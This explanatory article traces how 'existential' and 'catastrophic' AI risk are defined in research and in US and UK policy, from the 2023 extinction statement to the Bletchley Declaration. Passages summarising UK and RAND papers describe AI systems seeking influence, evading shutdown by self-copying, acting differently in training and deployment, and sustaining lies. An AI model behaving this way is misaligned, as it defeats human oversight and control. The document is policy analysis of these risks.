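# Why governments say "catastrophic" rather than "existential" about AI risk

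## What the two terms mean, and the 2023 statement on extinction

"Existential risk" and "global catastrophic risk" are terms for the worst things that could happen to humanity, such as nuclear war, engineered pandemics and the failure or misuse of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Both terms got their current meanings from academic writing in the 2000s. Their meanings overlap but are not identical. Since 2022, governments have used either term, or similar phrases, in laws and declarations that relate to AI.

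The difference in wording became conspicuous in May 2023, when hundreds of AI researchers and company heads signed a one-sentence warning about "extinction". Officials at the time mostly wrote "catastrophic". The US Congress had passed a Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act in 2022, and the governments that met at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023 warned of "catastrophic harm" from AI. But the US act also defines existential risk, a serving member of Congress signed the extinction warning, and the president of the European Commission repeated it in her annual address to the European Parliament.

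### The research definitions

In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) sorted risks by scope, which can be personal, local or global, and by intensity, which can be endurable or terminal. For example, the theft of a car is personal and endurable, while a genocide is local and terminal. Existential risks are both global and terminal. Bostrom defined them as risks whose bad outcome would either wipe out intelligent life that originated on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

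The word "permanently" in that definition excludes disasters from which humanity could eventually recover, such as a world war with conventional weapons, a Nazi-style Reich that lasted ten years, or a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan. The definition does include some outcomes that people live through. Bostrom calls sudden extinction a "bang" and names three other kinds of existential disaster. In a "crunch", human life continues but can never develop beyond a certain point. In a "shriek", an advanced civilization arises but realizes only a small part of what was possible and desirable. In a "whimper", we slowly and irrevocably lose whatever we value.

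Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020), which brought the subject to a wider readership, defines existential risks more briefly as those that "threaten the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Extinction is the obvious way for that to happen. Ord also includes a permanent collapse of civilization and an inescapable dystopia, in which civilization survives but has little or no value. He explicitly excludes new dark ages that would eventually end, however terrible they might be.

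"Potential" is harder to measure than a death toll. Bostrom concedes that nobody can tell which futures are "shrieks" without first knowing what is desirable. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves surveys several rival definitions, which differ on basic questions. One is whether to judge a catastrophe by how things in fact turn out or by how prospects looked when it struck. Another is whether the thing lost is "potential" or expected value and, if it is expected value, whose probabilities, or what kind, to use.

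Global catastrophic risk is a looser idea. In *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008) say the term has no sharp definition and use it for any risk that might do "serious damage to human well-being on a global scale". They would count an influenza pandemic that killed 10 million people or cost $10 trillion, even if some region escaped it, but not an earthquake that killed 10,000 people or cost $10 billion. They deliberately leave the range between these examples vague and see no need for a cut-off. By this standard, global catastrophes have happened many times, and their partial list includes the Black Death, the Taiping Rebellion, the Spanish flu and both world wars.

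They treat existential risks as an especially severe subset of global catastrophic risks. Extinction is therefore also a global catastrophe, so an official who writes "catastrophic" is using a term that covers extinction without singling it out. The table applies the definitions to five outcomes.

| Outcome | Global catastrophe? | Existential catastrophe (research sense)? | Human extinction? |
|---|---|---|---|
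| A pandemic kills 10 million people | Yes | No | No |
| Civilization collapses worldwide and later recovers | Yes | No | No |
| Civilization collapses worldwide and never recovers | Yes | Yes | No |
| People survive but permanently lose control of their future to AI | Yes | Yes | No |
| Everyone dies | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The fourth row matters most for AI. Companies, armies and ministries could hand over more and more decisions to AI systems until nobody can correct the systems or switch them off, and the systems' goals could be ones that no human would have chosen. People would go on living, perhaps quite comfortably, but would never again decide anything important. In Bostrom's faster version of this story, a badly programmed superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) could annihilate humankind, which he classifies as a bang. It could also take over and carry out its faulty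 goals while a civilization of some sort continues, which he classifies as a shriek. The same programming error might lead to either outcome. Researchers would call both outcomes existential, although only the first is extinction.

The case also fits the broader term poorly. It involves no deaths and possibly no economic loss, so it would not meet the 2008 markers of fatalities and dollars. It qualifies through the definition of the existential subset, where Bostrom and Cirkovic compare the quality of life after a disaster with what would otherwise have been possible. The loss of control would also have to be permanent. If people regained control after ten years, the episode would count as an endurable disaster, like the ten-year Reich.

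Readers outside the field tend to take "existential" to mean that everyone dies. *Existential catastrophe*, an entry on the effective altruism movement's discussion site, the EA Forum, lists human extinction first among the ideas that people confuse with the concept. Specialists add to the confusion. The review article *Extinction of the human species* gives the wide definition, which includes irrecoverable collapse and dystopia, but then discusses only extinction scenarios and uses the term interchangeably with extinction. The US act also limits the word to outcomes that would result in human extinction. Reporters used it in a similar way in May 2023. Kevin Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, opened his New York Times story on the extinction warning by calling AI a possible "existential threat to humanity", and *Tech world warns risk of extinction from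 AI*, from the Australian broadcaster ABC, has nearly the same phrase. These examples are not a survey of what the public understands, but they all lean toward the narrower meaning.

### The statement of May 30, 2023

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit in San Francisco, published the *Statement on AI Risk* on May 30, 2023. The statement, a single sentence of 22 words endorsed by its signatories, says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside ...". CAIS used "extinction" rather than "existential". It is the narrowest of the available terms and leaves out the permanent loss of control described above.

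Roose counted more than 350 signatories on the first day. They included the chief executives of three leading AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award for their work on neural networks, also signed. Yann LeCun, who shared that award and led AI research at Meta, had not signed. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) pointedly notes that no leaders from Meta had signed. It also names professors from Chinese universities and scholars of pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology among the supporters.

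Several signatories of the extinction statement held or had held public office. They included Ted Lieu, a serving member of the US House of Representatives; Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister; Angela Kane, a former UN High Representative for Disarmament Affairs; and Kersti Kaljulaid, a former president of Estonia.

According to the preamble, CAIS kept the statement succinct because people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and a short statement might make that easier. It was also meant to create "common knowledge" by showing experts who took the danger seriously how many others did. Dan Hendrycks, the director of CAIS, told Roose that many people in the industry had these worries but expressed them only in private. The statement was a single short sentence so that experts who disagreed about the exact dangers or remedies could all sign it. Hendrycks did not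 want "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions", which would have diluted the message. In the launch post, *Statement on AI Extinction*, the organizers also said they hoped to move AI "x-risk", the field's shorthand for existential risk, further into the Overton window, the range of views that people can hold in public without seeming extreme.

A longer open letter had shown the difficulty two months earlier. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit, gathered more than 1,000 signatures for a six-month pause in developing the largest AI models, but few came from the leading companies. Altman complained that the letter lacked technical nuance about where a pause was needed. In *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*, Fortune columnist David Meyer (2023) gave a less flattering explanation for the better turnout in May. He argued that a sentence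 about extinction makes the technology sound powerful and commits the companies to nothing that could limit their options later. That may well explain some of the executives' signatures, but it fits the many academics on the list much less well, since they had no products to sell. Meyer also repeated an objection to the March letter, that talk of distant dangers draws attention away from the propaganda and bias AI was already spreading.

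The statement's brevity also left it open to misreading. Within two days, the security expert Bruce Schneier, who had signed it, wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he did not think AI posed a risk of human extinction. He had read the sentence as a comparison that put pandemics, nuclear weapons and AI "in the same bucket", and he thought governments could surely spend as much effort on AI as on future pandemics. "Clearly I should have focused on the word 'extinction'", he admitted.

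The 2023 statement compares AI with pandemics and nuclear war, which are mostly catastrophic risks in the research sense. Bostrom and Cirkovic count the Spanish flu, which humanity survived, as a global catastrophe. Bostrom thought a full nuclear war between the superpowers might be existential, but only because nobody could be sure that it was not. The statement therefore names an extinction risk alongside two dangers that most people fear for other reasons. It says only that these risks should be priorities, while the headline of the press release made a claim about size by putting the risk of extinction from AI "on Scale with Nuclear War". Hendrycks used the comparison to make a more practical argument, that few people had thought about pandemics before COVID-19 and countries had managed to cooperate on nuclear weapons, so they could prepare for AI too.

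The statement's comparison leaves out climate change. CAIS did not address the omission in its stated reasons, but readers of the launch post offered guesses. One thought that mentioning climate in the United States would draw criticism from both political sides. Another pointed out that AI, like nuclear and biological weapons, involved fewer actors and a more abrupt danger than climate change.

Schneier was not the only signatory to use the word "catastrophic" in a title. In June 2023, weeks after the statement, Hendrycks and two CAIS colleagues, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside, published *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*. The paper groups the dangers under malicious use, competitive races between developers, accidents inside organizations, and "rogue" AIs that escape human control. CAIS was already writing at the time of the statement that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or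 existential risks", the news site TechSpot reported. The March letter, as quoted by Meyer, had also warned of "potentially catastrophic effects on society". Campaigners used both terms, choosing "extinction" for a single sentence meant to get attention and "catastrophic" for a survey of many different harms.

### How officials took it up

Company heads had been talking to governments about AI risk before the statement came out. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei met President Biden and Vice President Harris in May 2023. That month Altman told a Senate subcommittee that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong", which was milder than the statement he signed two weeks later. After the statement, somebody raised the question of extinction at the White House, and the newsletter *AI #14* noted with satisfaction that this time no one laughed. One observer's remark is slight evidence, but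 it suggests how odd the subject had sounded there before.

The most prominent official to adopt the sentence was Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, the EU's executive body. In her *2023 State of the Union Address* to the European Parliament on September 13, she recalled the warning by "hundreds of leading AI developers, academics and experts" and repeated their words about the risk of extinction, the Italian news agency ANSA (2023) reported. She then called for a global panel of scientists, technology companies and independent experts, modeled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate science for governments.

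Von der Leyen was quoting experts when she said "extinction", and she used their claim to argue for learning more and for acting together with other countries. Her other remarks on AI were more routine. Thomas Mangin, in *Ursula von der Leyen announces forthcoming initiative*, reports that she urged legislators to adopt the EU's AI Act as soon as possible and asked for AI that was "human-centric, transparent and responsible". She also announced a plan to open European supercomputers to AI companies. An official could evidently say "extinction" from one of the most visible platforms in European politics without presenting the risk as the Commission's own finding or building a policy around it.

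## The US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act and the RAND assessment

Two American senators chose the word "catastrophic" almost a year before the CAIS statement, so they were not reacting to it. On June 23, 2022, Rob Portman, a Republican from Ohio, and Gary Peters, a Democrat from Michigan, introduced the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which would require the federal government to assess the gravest risks to civilization and plan for them. Peters chaired the Senate's homeland security committee, and Portman was its senior Republican.

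Both senators presented the bill as preparedness. Peters spoke of keeping the country running through "cataclysmic incidents" in the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' press release *Peters Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Ensure Federal Government is Prepared*. Portman recalled COVID-19 and warned that new diseases or "runaway uses of emerging technology like artificial intelligence" might be "catastrophic to our country" in *Portman, Peters Bipartisan Bill to Ensure Federal Government is Prepared*, which announced that the committee had passed the bill. Neither press release mentions extinction or existential risk.

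The committee approved an amended version by voice vote on August 3. Michael McCaul, a Texas Republican, had introduced a companion bill in the House in late July, but ProPublica's *H.R.8574* shows no major action on it after its referral to a subcommittee the next day. In October, Peters and Portman offered their text as an amendment to the annual defense authorization bill, which often carries unrelated measures, and it became law as part of that bill. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2023 NDAA*, the House adopted the final text 350 to 80 on December 8, the Senate agreed 83 to 11 a week later, and President Biden signed it on December 23.

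### How the definitions changed

The enacted law differs from the senators' bill in two of its three main definitions. The table compares the U.S. Senate's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022), as the committee reported it, with the enacted text in section 821 of the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*.

| Term | Senate committee's text | Enacted text |
|---|---|---|
| Existential risk | "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction" | The same |
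| Global catastrophic risk | Events that could "significantly harm, set back, or destroy human civilization at the global scale" | Events that could "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale" |
| Global catastrophic and existential threats | Threats of "significant harm or destruction of human civilization at the global scale", or of human extinction | Threats of "systemic failure or destruction of critical infrastructure or significant harm to human civilization" |

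The October amendment, printed in the Congressional Record (2022), still has the older definitions, so they changed between October 11 and December 8, when the House adopted the text that became law.

The changes mainly affect lesser disasters. Anything that destroyed civilization or killed everyone would still qualify, because it would also significantly harm civilization. But the combined definition of threats now includes the failure of critical infrastructure and no longer contains the words "at the global scale". Read literally, it could cover a lasting collapse of the American power grid that left other countries unharmed, although the term it defines still contains the words "global" and "existential".

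Neither the sponsors' press releases nor the committee's report gives a reason for the change. The press releases date from the summer, before the change. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs published its report on the bill, *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022), on December 13, five days after the House vote, but the report explains the Senate's version and itself refers to risks that could "destroy human civilization". If anyone recorded a reason, it is more likely to be in the explanatory statement that accompanied the House text.

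The drafters made other changes in the same weeks. The Senate text required a forecast of whether the risks would rise or fall over the next 30 years, which the drafters shortened to 10 in the final text. They removed a review of intelligence collection and early-warning systems. They also replaced a duty to consult "experts on global catastrophic and existential risks" with a duty to consult experts on pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids and the other named hazards. The drafters may have wanted a law that emergency managers could carry out with specialists they already knew, or they may have been uncomfortable with the more apocalyptic language. The edits fit both explanations equally well.

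Even if its drafters were uncomfortable with the term, the act defines existential risk, and section 823 of the U.S. Code requires a report on "global catastrophic and existential risk". The act is therefore a poor example of a government avoiding the term, though its definition is narrow. Other official bodies have used broader definitions. For example, the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction has published one that includes "the irreversible end of development" as well as extinction.

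The definitions in the U.S. Code do not name AI. Their examples are pandemics, nuclear war, supervolcanoes, collisions with asteroids or comets, abrupt climate change, and threats from "the use and development of emerging technologies". The sponsors clearly had AI in mind, since their press releases mention it. The committee's report gives AI as an example of a technology that people might abuse with catastrophic results.

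### What the act requires

The Senate bill would have given the work to the President and a new interagency committee. By October the sponsors had reassigned it to the Secretary of Homeland Security, who under the final act shares it with the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), the department's disaster agency. They must coordinate an assessment with senior officials from across the government, including the Treasury, the Pentagon and NASA. The act gives the Secretary no new authority beyond this coordinating role.

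The first report to Congress was due by December 23, 2023, with another every ten years. It must include expert estimates of the cumulative risk over the next 30 years, with separate figures for likelihood and consequences. It must also list possible threats comprehensively, "including even those that may have very low likelihood", and explain what limits the government's ability to assess them.

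The rest of the act is about coping with a disaster. The department must add an annex to each of the Federal Interagency Operational Plans, which set out how federal agencies work together in an emergency. Each annex must contain a strategy for meeting basic needs, such as food, water, shelter and health services. Planners must assume that much of the country's infrastructure is not working, that state and local governments can barely function, and that the military is too busy to help much.

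The event that triggers the strategy can be much smaller than a global catastrophe. The act defines a "catastrophic incident" as a disaster that causes extraordinary casualties, damage or disruption "in an area", which could describe a severe earthquake. The planning duties also assume that some people survive. An annex about food and shelter is useful after a supervolcano erupts, but not after human extinction.

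The act sets no deadline for the annexes, and two other deadlines do not start until there is an annex. Provisions reprinted in the U.S. Code after section 824 require FEMA to lead an exercise, within a year of the annex, to test the strategy. A report to Congress is due within a year of the exercise.

As of late 2026, there is no obvious public record of the annex or the exercise. This is only weak evidence that FEMA has done neither, because the final act omits a clause in the Senate bill that would have made the strategy public. A National Level Exercise, one of the large drills that Congress requires FEMA to hold, began in April 2026. Legis1 describes it as a test of whether federal, state and private partners can coordinate a response. It is unclear whether this drill is connected to the act.

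### Three outcomes under the different definitions

The wording matters more for some outcomes than for others. The next table applies Bostrom's definition and the two statutory ones to three cases. It also applies a numerical threshold from a paper by Cernev for the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction. Under that threshold, an event is a global catastrophe if it causes more than 10 million deaths or more than $10 trillion in damage. Bostrom and Cirkovic had earlier used the same figures as examples but declined to set a cut-off.

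| Outcome | Existential (Bostrom)? | Existential (US Code)? | Global catastrophic (US Code)? | Over 10 million deaths or $10 trillion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Permanent human disempowerment without mass death | Yes | No | Probably, as a setback to civilization | Only if the damage exceeds $10 trillion |
| A pandemic that kills 12 million people | No | No | Probably, but the law sets no number | Yes |

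The definitions differ most on disempowerment. Bostrom would class it with extinction, but under American law it is at most a global catastrophic risk, and it might not meet the numerical threshold. The pandemic easily meets that threshold but is far from existential under either definition.

The answer "No" for disempowerment under the US Code assumes that extinction means no people are left. In *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) point out that this definition is open to dispute. Some researchers would call humanity extinct once fewer than 5,000 people remained. Others might say humanity had ended if people lived on without free will, under the control of "some powerful manipulative force". It seems unlikely that Congress had this in mind.

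### The 2024 RAND assessment

Willis and colleagues wrote their assessment at a research center that RAND, a large American policy research organization, runs for the Department of Homeland Security. The department's science directorate and FEMA requested the assessment to help them meet the act's requirements. RAND announced it as new in its October 31 newsletter, *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk* (2024), ten months after the first report to Congress was due. The assessment does not necessarily reflect the department's views, and RAND describes it as an input to FEMA's response to the act, so it may not be the required report to Congress.

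The RAND assessment reviews published research on AI, asteroids and comets, nuclear war, severe climate change, pandemics and supervolcanoes. The act names all of these except AI. It also lists "emerging technologies", for which RAND chose AI and synthetic biology, covering the latter under pandemics.

For each hazard, Willis and colleagues consider four kinds of consequence:

- mortality, by order of magnitude, from "millions or fewer" to "billions or more";
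- ecosystem instability, meaning damage to the natural systems on which people depend;
- societal instability, meaning disruption of economies and governments;
- reduced human capability, which includes losses of health, of relationships with other people and of control over one's environment.

The RAND assessment argues that deaths alone are too crude a measure, because an event could kill comparatively few people and still bring down governments and halt civil society. Planners who looked only at the death toll might overlook ways to prevent such an event or limit the damage. Research on how people perceive risk also supports a broader measure, since the public cares about dread, fairness, the environment and whether anyone can control the danger, as well as deaths.

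The researchers have similar doubts about Cernev's threshold, which they use only alongside other measures. Cancer kills about 10 million people a year and cardiovascular disease more than 20 million, but people don't seem to mean these when they talk about global catastrophes. The threshold apparently assumes a new and sudden event, so it fits slow processes badly. The researchers think AI might do its damage slowly, as people build it into critical infrastructure over many years.

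The assessment describes how each disaster could unfold, step by step, and where people might intervene. It does not center on probabilities, though readers of the act might expect it to. The researchers say that many of the hazards have too little evidence for a credible number, and that surveying experts would not help much when the experts have little evidence either. They also say the six hazards arise in such different ways that ranking them by probability would hide more than it showed.

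The RAND researchers give figures where the evidence allows. A supereruption happens about once in 15,000 years, and an asteroid or comet about 3 kilometers across, large enough to devastate the whole planet, hits the Earth about once in 10 million years. For nuclear war this century, published estimates run from negligible to more than 80 percent. A range that wide is of little use to a planner, which tends to support the researchers' case for not giving figures where the evidence is weak. Still, the act requires a cumulative estimate for the next 30 years, and the researchers do not list this among the tasks they took on.

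### What RAND concluded about AI

The researchers call the likelihood of an AI catastrophe "deeply uncertain", which in their field means that analysts do not know, or cannot agree on, how the system works, what the probabilities are or how to value the possible outcomes. They found little empirical evidence about the likelihood or consequences of such a catastrophe, and little rigorous modeling of them.

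The RAND assessment treats AI mainly as something that makes other dangers worse, "like pouring gas on a fire". People could misuse AI, or it could fail in ways that are hard to detect and correct, and either might raise the risk of nuclear war, a pandemic or the breakdown of important services. The assessment found "no compelling evidence" that an AI takeover could happen in the next 30 years and described such scenarios as "thought exercises in philosophical AI circles". That judgment dates from 2024, and AI systems have become far more capable since.

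AI researchers have given somewhat higher estimates in surveys than this tone suggests. In a 2022 survey of 559 machine learning researchers, the median respondent put the chance of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as extinction, at 5 percent. The figure in a similar 2019 survey was 2 percent. Willis and colleagues treat these numbers as a record of opinion in the field and a reason for more research. That seems fair, because the respondents had no better evidence than anyone else.

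The discussion of takeover is hard to reconcile with the rest of the assessment. The researchers ask what a highly capable AI would have to do to count as a global catastrophe, and say that even if people lost control of it, the route to catastrophe would be unclear. But their list of consequences includes the loss of people's control over their environment. If that loss were worldwide and severe, it would already be a catastrophe by their standards, and their summary lists "human disempowerment" among the most significant possible consequences of AI. They seem to have gone back to looking for physical destruction, although their framework was meant to cover other harms too.

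The RAND assessment's proposed remedies for AI risk are nearly all preventive. They include safer development, human oversight of high-risk decisions, monitoring after release, the ability to withdraw a system that misbehaves, and a pause in development until safety protocols exist. The assessment says the response and recovery category, which covers the work FEMA knows best, does not apply to AI because nobody knows what the country would be recovering from.

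### Two arguments for a broad category

The assessment contains two arguments for studying catastrophic and existential risks together. The researchers use these arguments to support their method, so the arguments are not evidence of why Congress chose its words.

The first is that nobody can tell in advance whether humanity would survive or recover from a given disaster. The researchers have high confidence that extinction would be permanent and that people can recover from lesser events. They have medium confidence in what is known about recovery from catastrophes, because there are some historical examples. They have low confidence in what is known about the collapse of civilization, including whether it would lead to recovery or extinction. Survivors of a collapse might be unable to deflect an asteroid, or might possess nuclear materials and pathogens. If the same event could lead to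 either recovery or extinction, it makes little sense for separate offices to plan separately for each outcome.

This is a good reason to study the risks together, but a weaker reason to avoid the word "existential". A risk is only a possibility, so an event can carry an existential risk even if humanity would probably recover from it. Bostrom drew almost the opposite conclusion from the same uncertainty when he counted a full nuclear war as a possible existential risk. The uncertainty makes it hard to classify disasters as either catastrophic or existential, and a cautious official could reasonably use either word.

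The second argument is ethical. Some utilitarians think that preventing extinction should outweigh almost everything else, because perhaps 80 trillion people could still be born. Critics reply that this sacrifices the living to people who may never exist. The political scientist Joseph Nye called it a "dictatorship of future generations over the present one". Others start from justice, human rights or duties to their own community, and would give priority to harms already happening, including those from today's AI. Willis and colleagues wanted a framework that people with any of these views could accept, and borrowed the philosopher John Rawls's idea of an "overlapping consensus", in which people support the same arrangement for different reasons.

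People who disagree about the value of future generations can agree that governments should try to prevent a pandemic that would kill hundreds of millions. The framework lets them use the same assessment, but they would probably still disagree about how to divide the budget. A utilitarian might spend most of it on reducing the small chance of extinction, while someone who cares mainly about people alive today might prefer flood defenses.

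A careful author can use a broad category and still distinguish catastrophic risks from existential ones. Lloyd Austin, then Secretary of Defense, had called climate change an existential risk, but AEI's *Global Existential Risks*, a commentary on the RAND assessment, emphasizes that the assessment does not identify it as one.

### The narrow question

In 2025 RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a study of the narrower question of whether AI could cause human extinction. The researchers examined three possible routes: nuclear weapons, pathogens and geoengineering (deliberate interference with the climate). According to ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist*, they concluded that extinction was possible but would be extremely difficult to bring about, and that pathogens were a bigger worry than the other two.

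Michael Vermeer, who co-wrote the study, explained it to a wider audience in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He started from the CAIS statement and wrote that, to him, pandemics and nuclear war were "real, tangible concerns, more so than AI doom". He still thought the risk was worth taking seriously, and favored better safety measures over ending AI research.

Researchers can more easily judge whether a scenario would leave anyone alive than whether civilization would lose its "potential". Humans are numerous, widely scattered and adaptable, so researchers often conclude that some would survive. But little follows from this about disasters short of extinction. AI that would struggle to kill everyone might still pose a serious risk of killing a billion people.

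The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* objected to the conclusion itself. It argued that if people permanently lost control to an AI system, the system would not need to act quickly, and extinction could follow much later by means that would not work against a humanity still in charge. On this view, the difficulty of killing everyone at once matters much less after control is lost, so the researchers should have asked how likely people are to lose it.

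The objection holds only if the loss of control would be permanent and the system would have some reason to get rid of people, and neither is certain.

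## The UK's frontier AI papers and the Bletchley Declaration

The British government used the word "existential" about AI before the CAIS statement appeared. Its March 2023 white paper on AI regulation proposed a central team to watch for risks that no single regulator covers. The paper gave "existential risks posed by artificial general intelligence", meaning AI that matches or outdoes people at most mental tasks, as an example of a high-impact but low-probability risk. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge quoted a researcher who found the passage "encouraging".

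The word "existential" came up again on May 24, six days before the CAIS statement, when Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to their joint statement, the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), they discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". Silicon UK drew on that phrase for its headline, *Downing Street Acknowledges ‘Existential’ Risk Of AI*. Neither document defines the word. Because the statement was joint, the wording may have come from the company heads.

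### The October papers

By autumn the UK government was preparing to host the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on November 1 and 2. On October 26 it released papers on the risks of frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models at least as capable as the most advanced ones of the day. The main one, *Frontier AI*, is a discussion paper with a notice that it is not government policy. Its reviewers included Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the CAIS statement, and Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist known for doubting the more dramatic claims about AI.

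The paper describes two ways in which people could lose control of AI. They might hand over more and more decisions, because AI is cheaper or better at them, until taking them back becomes too costly or risky. Or AI systems might try to increase their own influence. Such a system would need enough capability to overcome countermeasures and a disposition to reduce human control, which could come from a malicious user or from goals its developers never intended. The officials saw early signs of such capability in the models of 2023, which could maintain a lie throughout a simple deception game, but judged them too weak to pose much risk. AI systems have since become far more capable.

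The officials wrote that many experts were concerned that loss of control "could be permanent and catastrophic", while many others thought it very unlikely. A permanent loss of control is existential in Bostrom's sense, but the word "existential" does not appear in the main text, and "extinction" appears only in a note that quotes the CAIS statement. In the introduction, the officials named a different "overarching risk", that a loss of trust in AI would "permanently deny us and future generations its transformative positive benefits". This is close to Bostrom's idea of lost potential, except that the loss would come from using AI too little.

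The Government Office for Science (GO-Science), which advises ministers on scientific evidence, used the word "existential" more readily. It consulted more than 50 experts for the UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)*, which has a separate section on existential risk. This paper is not a statement of policy either. A note defines existential risk as "a risk of human extinction or societal collapse", which is wider than the American definition. Unlike Bostrom's definition, the annex's definition includes a collapse from which people later recover, but it apparently excludes a stable society whose members have permanently lost control to AI.

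GO-Science found "insufficient evidence to rule out" that future frontier AI could pose an existential threat if people failed to control it or it pursued goals in ways they had not intended. This is a weak claim, because it is hard to rule out much about technology that does not exist yet. The office added that many experts thought such a threat very unlikely and saw few plausible routes to it. Others worried that nobody could independently test claims about hypothetical systems.

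The summary replaces "very low likelihood" with "highly unlikely". The paper reprints the yardstick that British intelligence analysts use for such phrases. On that yardstick, "highly unlikely" means a chance of 10 to 20 percent, and anything up to 5 percent is a "remote chance". A reader who applied it would think that many experts saw a 10 to 20 percent chance of extinction or collapse, which is presumably not what GO-Science meant.

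To pose an existential risk, the office reasoned, a model would first need some control over systems with large effects, such as weapons or financial systems. It might take this control, or people might give it. The model would then have to manipulate those systems while defeating every attempt to stop it. The experts named five capabilities that would make this more likely:

- agency and autonomy;
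- the ability to evade shutdown or oversight, for example by copying itself to other computers;
- cooperation with other highly capable AI systems;
- situational awareness, which could lead a model to behave differently in training than in use;
- self-improvement.

No human or machine has to intend the harm. The paper also describes a company whose model comes to run several critical systems, which then fail in unexpected ways, and a society that becomes "irreversibly dependent" on systems it does not fully understand.

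The opening of City AM's *No10*, a newspaper story about the annex, left out much of this nuance. It reported that AI might have the potential to "wipe out the human race", although GO-Science's definition also covered societal collapse. The story later mentioned that GO-Science considered this "highly unlikely".

### Sunak's speech of October 26

Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, raised extinction only after describing less extreme risks. He told his audience at the Royal Society about chemical and biological weapons, terrorism and cybercrime, and then about the danger that "in the most unlikely but extreme cases" humanity could lose control of AI completely. He then read out the CAIS statement on the risk of extinction, and immediately added that people need not be "losing sleep over" this yet and that he did not want to be "alarmist". He noted that some experts thought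 it would never happen, but said leaders had a responsibility to act because the consequences would be very serious and many of the technology's own developers were warning of them.

Sunak's proposals were modest by comparison. Britain would not "rush to regulate", but it would set up an AI Safety Institute to test new models, and he would propose an international panel of experts inspired by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Von der Leyen had used the same quotation six weeks earlier to argue for a similar panel. Sunak went a little further by also citing the warning as a reason for a new public body.

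Sunak's attempt not to alarm people had mixed success. The Independent's headline, *Human extinction risk from AI on same scale as pandemics or nuclear* (2023), led with extinction and left out his caveats. Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit* opened with his reassurance instead.

### The Declaration, clause by clause

The governments at Bletchley Park jointly issued *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) on November 1. Its key sentence begins, "There is potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". It attributes this harm to the most significant capabilities of frontier models.

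The Bletchley Declaration refers to "serious, even catastrophic, harm" but does not define either level of harm by deaths or financial loss. The Declaration does not mention extinction, existential risk or the collapse of civilization. It also allows countries to classify risks according to "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks", so a government could sign without agreeing with the others about what counts as catastrophic. Human extinction, permanent disempowerment and a pandemic that killed 12 million people would all be catastrophic harms on any ordinary reading if AI caused them.

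"Either deliberate or unintentional" covers both a terrorist who uses a model to design a pathogen and a model that does damage nobody wanted. "Unintentional" matters more for loss of control, which comes up a few lines earlier, where the governments say that substantial risks may arise from misuse or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Alignment means making an AI system's goals and behavior fit what people want from it.

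This mild phrase could describe anything from a chatbot that ignores its instructions to an AI that nobody can switch off. The Declaration does not explicitly state that control problems could be catastrophic or permanent. But its sentence on catastrophic harm concerns the same models and includes unintentional harm, so it is fair to read the two together. The summit's host, Sunak (2023), did so the next day in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, saying that the statement dealt with everything from bias to "the most extreme risks of even losing control of AI completely". Loss of control also had its own session at the summit, which is summarised in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023 roundtable chairs summaries* (2023).

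### Signatures and drafting

Twenty-eight countries and the European Union endorsed the Declaration, including the United States, China, India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia, Nigeria and Ukraine. New Zealand joined in October 2024. Sunak was especially pleased that China had endorsed it. He recalled that some people had said he should not invite China, and others that he would never get its agreement.

The Bloomberg report *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable* (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023) quoted an earlier draft, dated October 16, that had gone out to the countries attending. The table compares that draft with the final text.

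| Subject | Draft of October 16 | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| The worst outcome | "significant, even catastrophic, harm" | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" |
| Where it comes from | "the most dangerous capabilities of these AI models" | "the most significant capabilities of these AI models" |
| Control | "AI systems may seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control" | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" |
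| Developers' special responsibility | Capabilities that are "unusually powerful and potentially dangerous" | Systems that are "unusually powerful and potentially harmful" |

The draft declaration already used the word "catastrophic" more than two weeks before the summit, so negotiators did not introduce it in the last round as a substitute for something stronger. They did remove a description of AI systems that seek influence for themselves. The government's discussion paper includes the same idea in nearly the same words and calls it controversial.

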